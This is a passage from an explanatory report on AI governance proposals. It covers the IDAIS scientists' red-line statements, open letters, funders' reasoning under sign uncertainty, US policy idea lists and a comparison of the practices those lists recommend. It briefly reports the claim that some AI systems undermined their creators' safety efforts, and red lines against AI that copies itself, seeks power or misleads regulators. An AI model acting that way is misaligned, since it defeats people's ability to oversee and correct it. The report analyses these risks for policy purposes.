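The authors quoted in the press release saw the problem very differently. Harari warns of human extinction. Philip Torr expects the benefits to outweigh the harms if people are careful, and names control of society by governments and industry as one of the biggest immediate risks. Frank Hutter wants more AI research, while Russell calls it "utterly reckless" to increase capabilities before anyone knows how to make the systems safe. They could all support safety cases, but they might well disagree about when a government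 should halt a project.

Unlike the 2023 survey, the paper had very few contributors with ties to the companies that would have to comply. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined the company after the manuscript was written. The paper's recommendations are therefore less likely to reflect what companies found convenient, but its contributors also had less inside knowledge of how burdensome compliance would be.

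### Objections to the plan

Russell expected companies to object that regulation stifles innovation. He called this ridiculous and said that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. That doesn't answer the objection, because fewer rules could still cost AI companies more to follow. The paper offers a better reply by exempting small models and relaxing the requirements if progress slows.

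A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to Bengio and colleagues' paper, arguing that a safety movement that tries to deny armies and governments AI tools for manipulation will provoke retaliation, and should concentrate on policies that don't take away capabilities the US military wants. The paper treats mass manipulation as a danger and criticises existing rules for excluding military AI, but it doesn't ask governments to give up manipulation tools. Still, the comment identifies a real gap, because the plan relies on governments to restrain AI and doesn't explain who would keep those governments in check.

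A more serious difficulty is that automatic triggers depend on tests that, by the paper's own account, can't reliably rule out dangerous capabilities. The paper recommends large safety margins to compensate, so strict rules would sometimes apply to harmless systems. Safety cases have a similar problem, because the paper calls rigorous risk assessment of the most advanced AI an open challenge. If nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a very capable system, requiring one effectively bans such systems until somebody can.

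Russell, a co-author, said in October 2023 that if developers can't demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Other experts might not go so far. In the 2024 thresholds survey, respondents were on average exactly neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

### Western and Chinese scientists on red lines

Russell made that remark after the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings he started with Bengio, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. At each meeting, a small group of scientists and governance experts from China, the West and elsewhere discusses AI risks for a few days and produces a joint statement. Between 19 and 32 people signed each of the first four statements.

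| Meeting | Main subject | Notable request |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from advanced AI | Shut down any system that crosses a red line, including all copies |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Specific red lines | Let countries into global markets only if their AI rules meet a global standard |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Require a high-confidence safety case above a capability threshold |
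| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Set red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks | Set thresholds for testing and delayed release, backed by a legal compact |

The first statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), called for registration of powerful models, independent audits and clear red lines, but didn't say what the lines should be. It also called for shutting down "all copies" of a model that crosses a red line, which would be very hard if anyone can download the model.

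Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supplied the missing list. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
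- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines

Some of these lines are open to interpretation. Two people can agree that AI shouldn't "unduly" gain influence but disagree about whether an AI system that manages a bank's investments has already done so. The line on cyberattacks is clearer, and it is unusually strict because it prohibits the ability to carry out attacks as well as the attacks themselves.

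IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, 2024) deals with enforcement and proposes early-warning thresholds below the red lines. Models under a threshold would need only limited testing, while those above it would need a safety case. States could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or deployment. An international body would bring national safety authorities together, and new global funds would pay for ways to verify what developers and other states claim about their AI.

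AI systems later began to approach these red lines. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Shanghai statement warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. The London statement, reproduced in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), reported that some of the most advanced systems could carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks. It predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year.

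For systems with such abilities, the London signatories asked developers to check users' identities, give defenders early access so that they can fix flaws, and delay wider release where necessary. For biology, they asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous material out of the training data. These requests were more practical and detailed than the earlier ones, but weaker in one respect, since the signatories didn't ask anyone to shut down systems that the Beijing rule arguably prohibited. That may have been realistic, because by 2026 defenders needed the same tools to find flaws before attackers did.

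The organisers chose a different subject each time and the signatories varied, so changes between the statements don't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Loss of control dominated the Shanghai meeting, but the London statement mentions it only near the end, as one of the risks ahead.

Chinese participation gives these statements a value that a larger Western petition would lack. Signatories in Beijing included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. A researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The organisers report that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, though this did not commit them to any policy.

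The first two IDAIS statements and both versions of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, all published between October 2023 and May 2024, asked for a third of AI research spending to go to safety. These four texts are not fully independent, because six of the 19 people who signed the first IDAIS statement also co-wrote the paper, as did eight of the 24 who signed the second, in Beijing. The Venice statement replaced the figure with "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, and the London statement gave no figure.

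### A call for red lines that doesn't choose them

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. It urges governments to agree on clear, verifiable and enforceable limits on AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers invite people "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, and they review each submission, so the list is more selective than a public petition.

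The campaign gives about a dozen examples of limits, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI that copies itself without permission. But it doesn't endorse any specific limit, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It also warns that its explanations may not reflect every signatory's views. Signing therefore means supporting the idea of limits and a deadline. That probably made it possible for both OpenAI's chief scientist and the campaign group PauseAI to support the campaign, although they would set very different limits.

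Some of the examples are also narrower than the Beijing statement's prohibitions. The campaign's line on cyberattacks covers only the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, so a company could still build one and restrict access to it. Governments would find this narrower limit easier to accept, as would companies that want to sell such systems to vetted defenders.

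On 24 September 2026, just over three months before the deadline, the two organisers and a third group, AI Safety Connect, made a more specific request. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A similar limit was the first item on the Beijing list two and a half years earlier.

### More signatures, shorter texts

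Statements written to attract many signatures usually ask for less detail. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It kept the statement short so that experts who took the risk seriously could find out how many others did. The signatures are good evidence of how widely experts share that concern, but they don't show what the signatories think about audits, licences or budgets.

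The Future of Life Institute published a short statement on 22 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), and it soon had over 1,000 signatories. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligent AI that would be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The first condition would be hard to apply, because the result would depend on which scientists were asked, how the question was worded and how much agreement was required.

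*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask for a slowdown now. The signatories argue that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. One of them warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The signatures are evidence that many people at the companies these tools would restrain want the option of slowing down, which the *Science* paper couldn't show.

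The same month, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly met at the Vatican and adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The declaration calls for slowing both arms races, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's report, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

Requests for international oversight have also become stronger. In October 2023 the first IDAIS statement asked countries to work towards an "international coordination process" for advanced AI. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that the researchers wanted an institution with power over developers. Hinton and Bengio again signed, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

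## Which goals have funders judged worth backing under deep uncertainty?

Signing a call for an international regulator takes little effort, but a foundation that wants one has to pay people to work on it, and should first ask whether success would make the world safer or more dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has explained its reasoning on such questions at unusual length. It had no concrete list of goals for AI governance in 2020, but by 2026 it was advertising for people to found the organisations it wanted to exist.

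### When success might do harm

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, described the funder's priorities in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). It aimed to improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Muehlhauser was encouraged by a precedent in nuclear policy. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation, which produced a report on the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. After being briefed on the report, US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar introduced a law to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their stockpiles. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

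Muehlhauser was unsure whether most intermediate goals in AI governance would be beneficial, whereas few people doubted the benefit of having fewer unguarded warheads. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, but it would also leave less time to develop safeguards.

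This is sign uncertainty, and it differs from ordinary doubt about whether a project will work. Muehlhauser illustrates the difference with two hypothetical grants of $1 million each, here called A and B:

| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of almost no impact | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of 100 units of benefit | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of 100 units of harm | 0% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 | (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × -100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 |
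| Cost per unit of expected benefit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Both grants have a 40% chance of doing a lot of good. B is twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but its expected benefit is only half of A's. A funder that wanted at least one unit of expected benefit for every $40,000 would approve A and reject B. If B's chance of harm rose to 40%, its expected benefit would be zero.

Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures in return for a few very large successes. A funder using this approach can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty (uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm) more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other work, such as grants to engineers for technical research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers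 want).

The example also explains why research appealed to the funder. If a study could show in advance whether grant B would do harm, the funder could cancel the grant in those cases. The expected benefit would then rise from 20 units to 40, so the study would add as much expected benefit as the original grant. Real studies are never that reliable, but even a partial answer could be valuable before a funder commits much larger sums.

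Another response is to look for robustly helpful goals, which are expected to do good across the plausible ways AI development could go. This is a stricter test than a high expected benefit. Suppose two futures are equally likely. One goal would do 10 units of good in either future, while a second would do 100 units of good in one and 40 units of harm in the other, for an average of 30 units of good. Only the first goal is robustly helpful, although a funder who trusted these numbers would choose the second. Muehlhauser describes his example as normal cost-benefit analysis, so he wasn't demanding robustness for its own sake. But a goal that looks good in every future is much easier to defend when nobody trusts the numbers.

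### What the funder backed without a list

Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals in 2020, because its expectations about their effects were still changing as staff learned more. It nevertheless made 37 grants between 2015 and 2020 that were at least partly about AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. They mostly supported four kinds of work:

- research on how AI might develop, which abilities could transform society, and which goals would help
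- research and advocacy for the few goals that staff had come to favour, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems, and wider awareness of how hard this is
- field-building, such as scholarships and career advice
- training and advice for governments, companies and others, especially on issues like technological competition between great powers

Most of this work gives people knowledge, skills or contacts that they could use in many different futures. That makes it a reasonable choice for a funder who can't yet tell which policies to support, but it doesn't remove sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether the work will do more good than harm. A scholarship might launch the career of someone who later campaigns for a harmful law, and better advice on great-power competition might help a government compete harder. Muehlhauser listed work that he suspected had improved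 the odds of a good outcome, but added that some sign uncertainty typically remained even for that work.

One of the main grantees was the Centre for the Governance of AI, which later ran the 2023 survey of practices for AGI labs. The funder, which had no list of its own, therefore funded some of the institutions that later wrote consensus lists.

### Veterans who couldn't agree

Several months later, Muehlhauser (2021) was more candid about the difficulty in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written for longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the very long-run future. After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, he reported "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. Two years later, 98% of the experts in the survey of AGI lab practices agreed with several of its items.

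People who had worked on the subject for years also disagreed about questions more basic than policy. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with methods like today's, and how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe. There may have been even less consensus than a few years earlier, and Muehlhauser thought this might be partly because the field had more veterans and so more views.

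He described three obstacles that reinforced one another. Very few people shared the funder's outlook and had the right skills. The funder could have paid people with other motives to pursue specific goals, but it mostly didn't know which goals to choose. It could have paid for research to find out, but outsiders found it hard to do that research without thinking from a longtermist perspective, so the research depended on the same small group of people.

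Muehlhauser thought the funder could put a lot of money behind a goal without expert consensus, if its own staff were confident enough. But he saw the disagreement among experts as evidence that the questions were hard and that staff should be less confident too. He noted that strategic agreement had been easier to reach in the funder's work on preventing pandemics.

He advised individuals to build skills and credibility that would be useful later. He guessed that if a period of crucial decisions about AI came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Someone who had earned a senior job in government by then could act on whatever the field had learned. This is a sensible way to handle sign uncertainty if there is time to wait, but it works much less well if the crucial decisions come early.

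### Polling experts about goals

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 of them (47%) replied. The researchers chose people they had reason to believe knew about longtermist AI governance.

The questionnaire illustrated how specific an intermediate goal should be with examples from global health and development, such as better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals and suggested others. They also described their "theory of victory", the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. Finally, they said when they expected transformative AI and how likely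 they thought an existential catastrophe was.

These questions suited a funder better than those in the 2023 survey, because asking whether a goal should get money is closer to a grantmaker's decision than asking whether labs "should" do something. The theories of victory might also have helped explain disagreements, because someone who expects success to come from a treaty between governments will value different goals from someone who expects it to come from one careful company.

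The public announcement contains no ratings, and readers at first had to request access to the results. Rethink Priorities later opened them to anyone with the link, partly because it had changed its view of the risks and benefits of sharing, but it kept a policy on how people could share them. The survey could therefore inform funders without becoming a public list, unlike the 2023 survey, whose counts anyone can quote and check.

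A more basic objection is that polling is the wrong way to find good goals. On this view, researchers should start from the outcome they want, such as people surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and work backward to what would have to happen first. They should look for the main barriers, identify the options, and have critics attack each proposal. This could turn up a valuable goal that nobody had thought of, whereas survey respondents mostly rate goals that the researchers already know about. Surveys would still help people learn what others in the field think.

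The objection is right about what a survey can discover, although Rethink Priorities did ask for additional goals. But working backward had also produced disappointing results. Muehlhauser warned in 2021 that several people, himself included, had tried to work out which goals were worth pursuing and hadn't produced much more clarity or agreement. It was very hard to make such work correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on. People who disagree about how AI will develop will also work backward to different goals, and a survey can at least show where they disagree.

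### Twelve tentative ideas

Other staff at the same funder were also wary of committing to policies. In February 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, published two posts on what AI companies and major governments could do. For companies, he favoured alignment research, strong security, safety standards, less hype, and arrangements that let a company put safety ahead of profit when it mattered. He preferred steps with limited downsides that would be useful in many futures. He was less enthusiastic about open-sourcing models and about companies' efforts to raise awareness of AI.

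Karnofsky had fewer suggestions for governments. Most of the ways they might get involved at that point made him nervous, partly because governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. A mistaken law can last for decades, compared with perhaps a year for a company policy.

Two months later, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, listed policies that he thought would probably reduce existential risk. Many people had been asking him for ideas after recent advances in AI. The list is in no order of priority:

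| Idea | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Software export controls | Limit the spread of the most capable models and restrict some access through APIs |
| Security features on leading chips | Let authorities check compliance, limit how people use chips, or shut them down in an emergency |
| Chip tracking and licences for large clusters | Show the government where large amounts of computing power are |
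| Licences to develop frontier models | Show the government who is building potentially dangerous models |
| Information security requirements | Make it harder to steal models, including during training |
| Testing and evaluation requirements | Include some testing by an independent auditor |
| Funding for specific kinds of safety research | Improve alignment, interpretability and evaluation |
| Funding for defensive information security | Develop better ways to protect models |
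| A narrow antitrust exemption | Let developers cooperate on safety and security |
| Incident reporting | Let regulators track harms and close calls, confidentially where necessary |
| Clearer liability for developers | Give companies a financial reason to invest in safety |
| Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | Provide an off switch, such as a power cutoff that isn't connected to a network |

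The proposals depend on each other. Muehlhauser points out that security requirements for frontier models are hard to enforce if the government doesn't know who is developing the models, so licences have to come first. Limits on computing power need chip tracking, because they are pointless if someone can assemble a large cluster in secret. Someone who supports security rules but opposes tracking may be rejecting a measure those rules rely on.

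He warned that none of the 12 had received enough scrutiny and that they could turn out "net-negative" in many ways, even if his general view of AI was right. For example, his list includes money for safety research, which could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control if the government doesn't specify the research carefully enough, because some of the money would speed up AI progress instead. Many experts opposed each idea, nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail to implement immediately, and he wrote that the post shouldn't convince anyone.

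These warnings are much stronger than any in the surveys, and they make the list hard to use as evidence. Muehlhauser gives little of his reasoning and no probabilities, so readers can't repeat the calculation he made for grants A and B. He was also speaking for himself, not his employer. He sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares, and several of the proposals would have applied to that company.

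### The options left off the list

Muehlhauser also names five types of policy that he left out on purpose, and his reasons show how sign uncertainty affected his choices.

The clearest case is spending to strengthen the US AI industry, such as subsidies for chip factories. Muehlhauser had weakly favoured such policies a year earlier, but he now weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He thought more analysis could change his mind again. High-skilled immigration was a possible exception, because it moves talent instead of creating it, but he wasn't sure about that either. A national research cloud, which would give more researchers access to computing power, seemed unhelpful to him because it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerous models.

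He saw benefits and drawbacks in the export controls the US had already imposed on chips and chip-making equipment. Some of his 12 ideas might depend on these controls, because restricting equipment helps keep the supply chain unified, and rules applied to a single supply chain can reach most of the world's advanced chips.

The other two omissions had less to do with uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm. One was rules that would slow AI without directly making it safer, such as a ruling that copyright exceptions don't cover training data. Muehlhauser thought these might gain useful time, but he preferred measures that would let governments slow AI later, when the danger was greatest. The other was global regulation. He thought it was needed, but he hadn't seen a proposal for a new treaty or institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He suggested that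 the US act first and then persuade other countries to join.

That last judgement differs sharply from the scientists' repeated calls for international bodies in their statements. The scientists named what they thought the world needed, while Muehlhauser left out a goal he agreed with because he couldn't see a way to achieve it.

### An economist's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He accepted some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, noting that new iPhones also need regulatory approval and that this hasn't held back progress much. He couldn't judge the proposals on licensing, security and testing because he didn't know how strict the standards would be or who would set them. Respondents to the thresholds survey divided over much the same questions a year and a half later.

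He firmly opposed security features on chips, which he saw as a plan for "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned". He predicted that such rules would drive activity underground, and complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind them. He also opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm, and asked whether restrictions on access meant banning all open-source AI.

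Cowen overstates the scope of the chip proposal. He asks whether he could still bring in a computer from Mexico, but Muehlhauser was writing about the cutting-edge chips that companies use in large numbers to train frontier models. The worry about surveillance is still serious, because a government that can monitor chips and switch them off remotely could later lower the threshold or use the power for other purposes. The only safeguard the proposal offers against this is monitoring that doesn't leak companies' secrets.

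Cowen also asks why a list with so many regulations doesn't include ending the public spending that speeds up AI. He sarcastically suggests banning Canadians from moving to the US because they have contributed so much to AI research. Muehlhauser had considered subsidies and immigration in a footnote. He declined to recommend more subsidies but didn't propose cutting existing ones, so the footnote doesn't answer Cowen's question. If faster progress is dangerous, ending a subsidy might reduce the danger without requiring anyone to be monitored.

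Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work and has invested in AI companies, published a shorter set of priorities. He wanted certification of data centres, speed limits for AI, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with the power to veto risky projects, and global off-switches. Muehlhauser's list also includes liability and off-switches, and its licences for large clusters resemble certified data centres. Speed limits and vetoes go further because they would directly restrain companies that had met every other requirement.

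### Only two clear recommendations

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, published a much shorter list in a guest post by Marsh, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Marsh looked for policies that the US government could begin within two or three years. Some proposals that seemed excellent at first became "messy and confusing" once he traced their effects through a scenario, and only two were clear enough for him to recommend.

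Marsh sorts possible futures into four plans:

| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow AI development and verify that both comply |
| B | The US government builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on safety research |
| C | Companies race, and the leading ones are somewhat concerned about safety |
| D | Companies race, and the leader isn't concerned |

He considers Plan A by far the safest and also the least likely. The best policies would therefore make Plan A more likely and improve the outcome under the other plans, or at least not worsen it. This is a practical test of whether a policy is robustly helpful.

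The first recommendation is a joint congressional committee on AGI. It could run for two years, hold hearings, and order company leaders to testify and hand over confidential information. Marsh thinks that very few members of Congress understand how quickly AI could advance, and that existing committees are too busy to learn.

The other is a two-part chip policy. The government would build a registry of where the world's AI chips are and who owns them, using its intelligence agencies to locate data centres abroad. It would also fund technology that restricts a data centre to running approved models, so that nobody could secretly train a new one there. Companies would be less likely to fight such an agreement than one that made them unplug their chips, because they could keep selling access to their existing models.

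Marsh then lists five policies about which he has low confidence:

| Policy | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres secure against state-level attackers | Prevents rivals from stealing models | Hides AI progress from outsiders and strengthens the incentive to race |
| Preparing to sabotage rival data centres | Increases the US lead | Makes a deal less likely and could provoke an attack |
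| Export controls on AI chips | Deny China computing power | Encourage smuggling and Chinese chip production |
| Export controls on chip-making equipment | Delay China's own production | May speed up China's equipment industry in the long run |
| A US "Manhattan Project" for AI | Reduces racing between US companies | Concentrates power and may be badly run |

The effect of export controls depends partly on who wants a deal. If the US is keen and China is reluctant, a stronger American position could persuade China to negotiate. If both are interested, the same advantage could make racing look safer to the US and leave the two sides with less to agree on. Outsiders can't easily observe either government's intentions, so it is hard for them to tell whether the controls would help or harm.

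The most surprising entry is information security requirements, which were among Muehlhauser's 12 ideas. Most respondents in the 2023 survey also wanted labs to have very strong security. Marsh agrees that strong security would greatly reduce theft. But weak security also works a little like transparency, and a company that expects rivals to steal its models has less reason to rush ahead. Preventing theft may well matter more than either of these effects, but asking whether labs should have good security doesn't prompt respondents to consider them.

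His two favourites could also do more harm than good. He concedes that bringing more AI experts into the federal government could make bad regulation or a seizure of control over the industry more likely, though he considers this a minor drawback. A better-informed Congress could also write bad laws. A registry of foreign data centres would help to verify a treaty, but it would also help anyone planning the sabotage he worries about. The case for both depends on his view that a deal with China is achievable and much safer than a race. Someone who thought China would cheat would see less value in the registry.

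### From waiting to recruiting founders

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals on many of the topics its staff had once found too uncertain. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, as published under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving, covered six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, policies for frontier companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The examples of company policies included model evaluations, red lines, incident reporting and third-party audits, all of which appear in the surveys or the scientists' statements.

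The call mostly funded people to develop these ideas and check whether they were good. It invited applicants to propose a different way of implementing a policy, or to argue that the policy would be unfeasible or unwise. Applicants also had to identify how their own projects could go wrong, which shifted some of the work of spotting harmful effects from the funder to them. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, small enough for the funder to stop if the results were poor.

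The call closed on 25 January 2026, and Coefficient Giving moved more of its staff to looking for gaps and filling them. Muehlhauser had explained why in December 2025, in Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. Funders weren't receiving promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. He gave seven examples of gaps:

- policy work in important countries that funders had neglected
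- better specifications of how AI models should behave
- security software for AI companies, for example to block attempts to steal a model
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in the real world
- ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis
- a stronger system for tracking and reporting incidents
- technology for verifying international AI treaties

The funder would now design a project, find a founder and persuade that person to take the money. The goals are fairly specific compared with those of 2020, and several would be robust. For example, a crisis hotline or an incident database is useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Better security is the obvious exception if Marsh's argument is right.

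According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

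The main reason was that many experts, including the head of this programme, had come to expect transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expected other donors to give much more money, and wanted organisations to be ready to use it. Muehlhauser's 2021 advice to build credibility over many years makes less sense if transformative AI arrives that soon.

Coefficient Giving also changed how it makes decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Within 12 days of the first conversation, the funder approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It now wants to "bet big from the start" where it is confident, whereas in its earlier call for proposals it preferred to start with small grants and renew them. Starting small limits the damage if a project proves harmful,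 but it is slow, and a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years may reasonably accept more risk of error. The announcement doesn't mention sign uncertainty, so readers can't tell how staff weighed speed against the risk of harm.

Coefficient Giving opened a public search for founders in September 2026. Its *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors, and argues that AI needs similar institutions and people to start them. Each project suggested in its *Build something important* has the endorsement of "a grantmaker who has thought about the problem". Requiring only one endorsement suits a funder that wants variety and speed, but it also means that a listed idea may have no support from the rest of the staff or the wider field.

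Muehlhauser, who proposed the 12 ideas, has since handed over most of his work on US AI policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, would lead the funder's US AI policy work. Muehlhauser's team now concentrates on AI governance and international policy.

### Funders with other worries

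Funders who worry about different harms choose different goals. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, which ten philanthropies launched in September 2026, offers $10 million for American projects in education, work and the economy, and culture. The people most affected by AI, such as workers, students and artists, must set each project's aims. Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, so many projects that suit one funder would be ineligible for the other.

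Humanity AI responds to uncertainty by letting the affected communities decide what counts as a benefit, which safety funders rarely do. This works best for harms people can already see, such as an employer using AI to replace staff. Teachers have no special insight into whether export controls would make a treaty with China more likely. But safety funders have also found that question very difficult, and they decide on behalf of people they haven't consulted.

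Humanity AI (2026) gives priority to open-weight or open-source models when a project relies on AI models. Muehlhauser wanted to limit the spread of the most capable models. These positions are compatible when a community project uses a small open model that poses no catastrophic risk, but they would conflict if open models became dangerous enough to restrict.

Funders are also uncertain about how much money they will have. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier labs will lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that much of major donors' wealth is tied to AI, including that of Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. A crash could therefore cut off grants just after the new organisations had expanded, although one commenter on Chen's questions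 thought that funding would also be much less valuable then.

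## Which practices recur across the lists, and which divide experts?

Outside audits, dangerous capability evaluations and incident reporting are the only three of twelve well-known practices with clear support on all five main lists. None of the lists supports sharing between rival labs without reservation. For a funder or official looking for safe choices, counting the lists that include a practice is a less reliable guide than it seems, because the lists use the same words for different things and many of the same people worked on them.

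### Twelve practices on five lists

The five lists are the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, the 2024 survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, the main report of the 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues, the 2024 *Science* paper by a different team of Bengio and colleagues, and the 12 policy ideas that Muehlhauser published in April 2023. They take different forms, so "recommended" needs a separate test for each:

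- **2023 survey:** at least 80% of the people who answered agreed and fewer than 10% disagreed. If several items cover one practice, most of them have to pass.
- **2024 survey:** the researchers made the measure, or a broader measure that includes it, one of their eight priorities.
- **Singapore Consensus:** the writers ask for research that would make the practice possible or improve it.
- ***Science* paper and Muehlhauser's ideas:** the text asks for the practice and raises no doubt about that item in particular.

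"Reservations" means a list includes the practice but it falls short of this test, or the list supports only a limited version. "Absent" means the list could have included the practice but didn't. "Out of scope" means the list's subject or audience rules it out, as with government licences on a list of things companies should do. Phrases such as "for powerful models" don't count as reservations, since most items have one, and neither do Muehlhauser's warnings about his whole list.

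| Practice | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | Singapore 2026 | *Science* 2024 | Muehlhauser 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Incident reporting | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
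| Safety research funding or staff | Recommended | Reservations | Recommended | Recommended | Reservations |
| Pausing or shutting down | Recommended | Recommended | Out of scope | Recommended | Reservations |
| Information security | Recommended | Reservations | Absent | Recommended | Recommended |
| Notice to governments | Reservations | Reservations | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Risk thresholds | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent |
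| Chip or compute tracking | Out of scope | Out of scope | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Licensing | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Recommended | Recommended |
| Limits on open-weight release | Reservations | Reservations | Reservations | Absent | Recommended |
| Sharing between labs | Reservations | Absent | Reservations | Absent | Reservations |

Some of these entries were close calls. Safety staffing narrowly missed the 2024 priorities, although the 15 conference attendees who rated an earlier version of that list had put it in their top five. Muehlhauser wants to control the export of frontier models "to anyone", which would seem to rule out posting them online, though he doesn't mention open-weight models by name. On pausing, he asks for the means to shut down large training runs in an emergency, and puts less priority on slowing AI progress now. In the Singapore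 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues look for ways to give auditors access without exposing a company's secrets, but don't treat model theft as a separate research topic.

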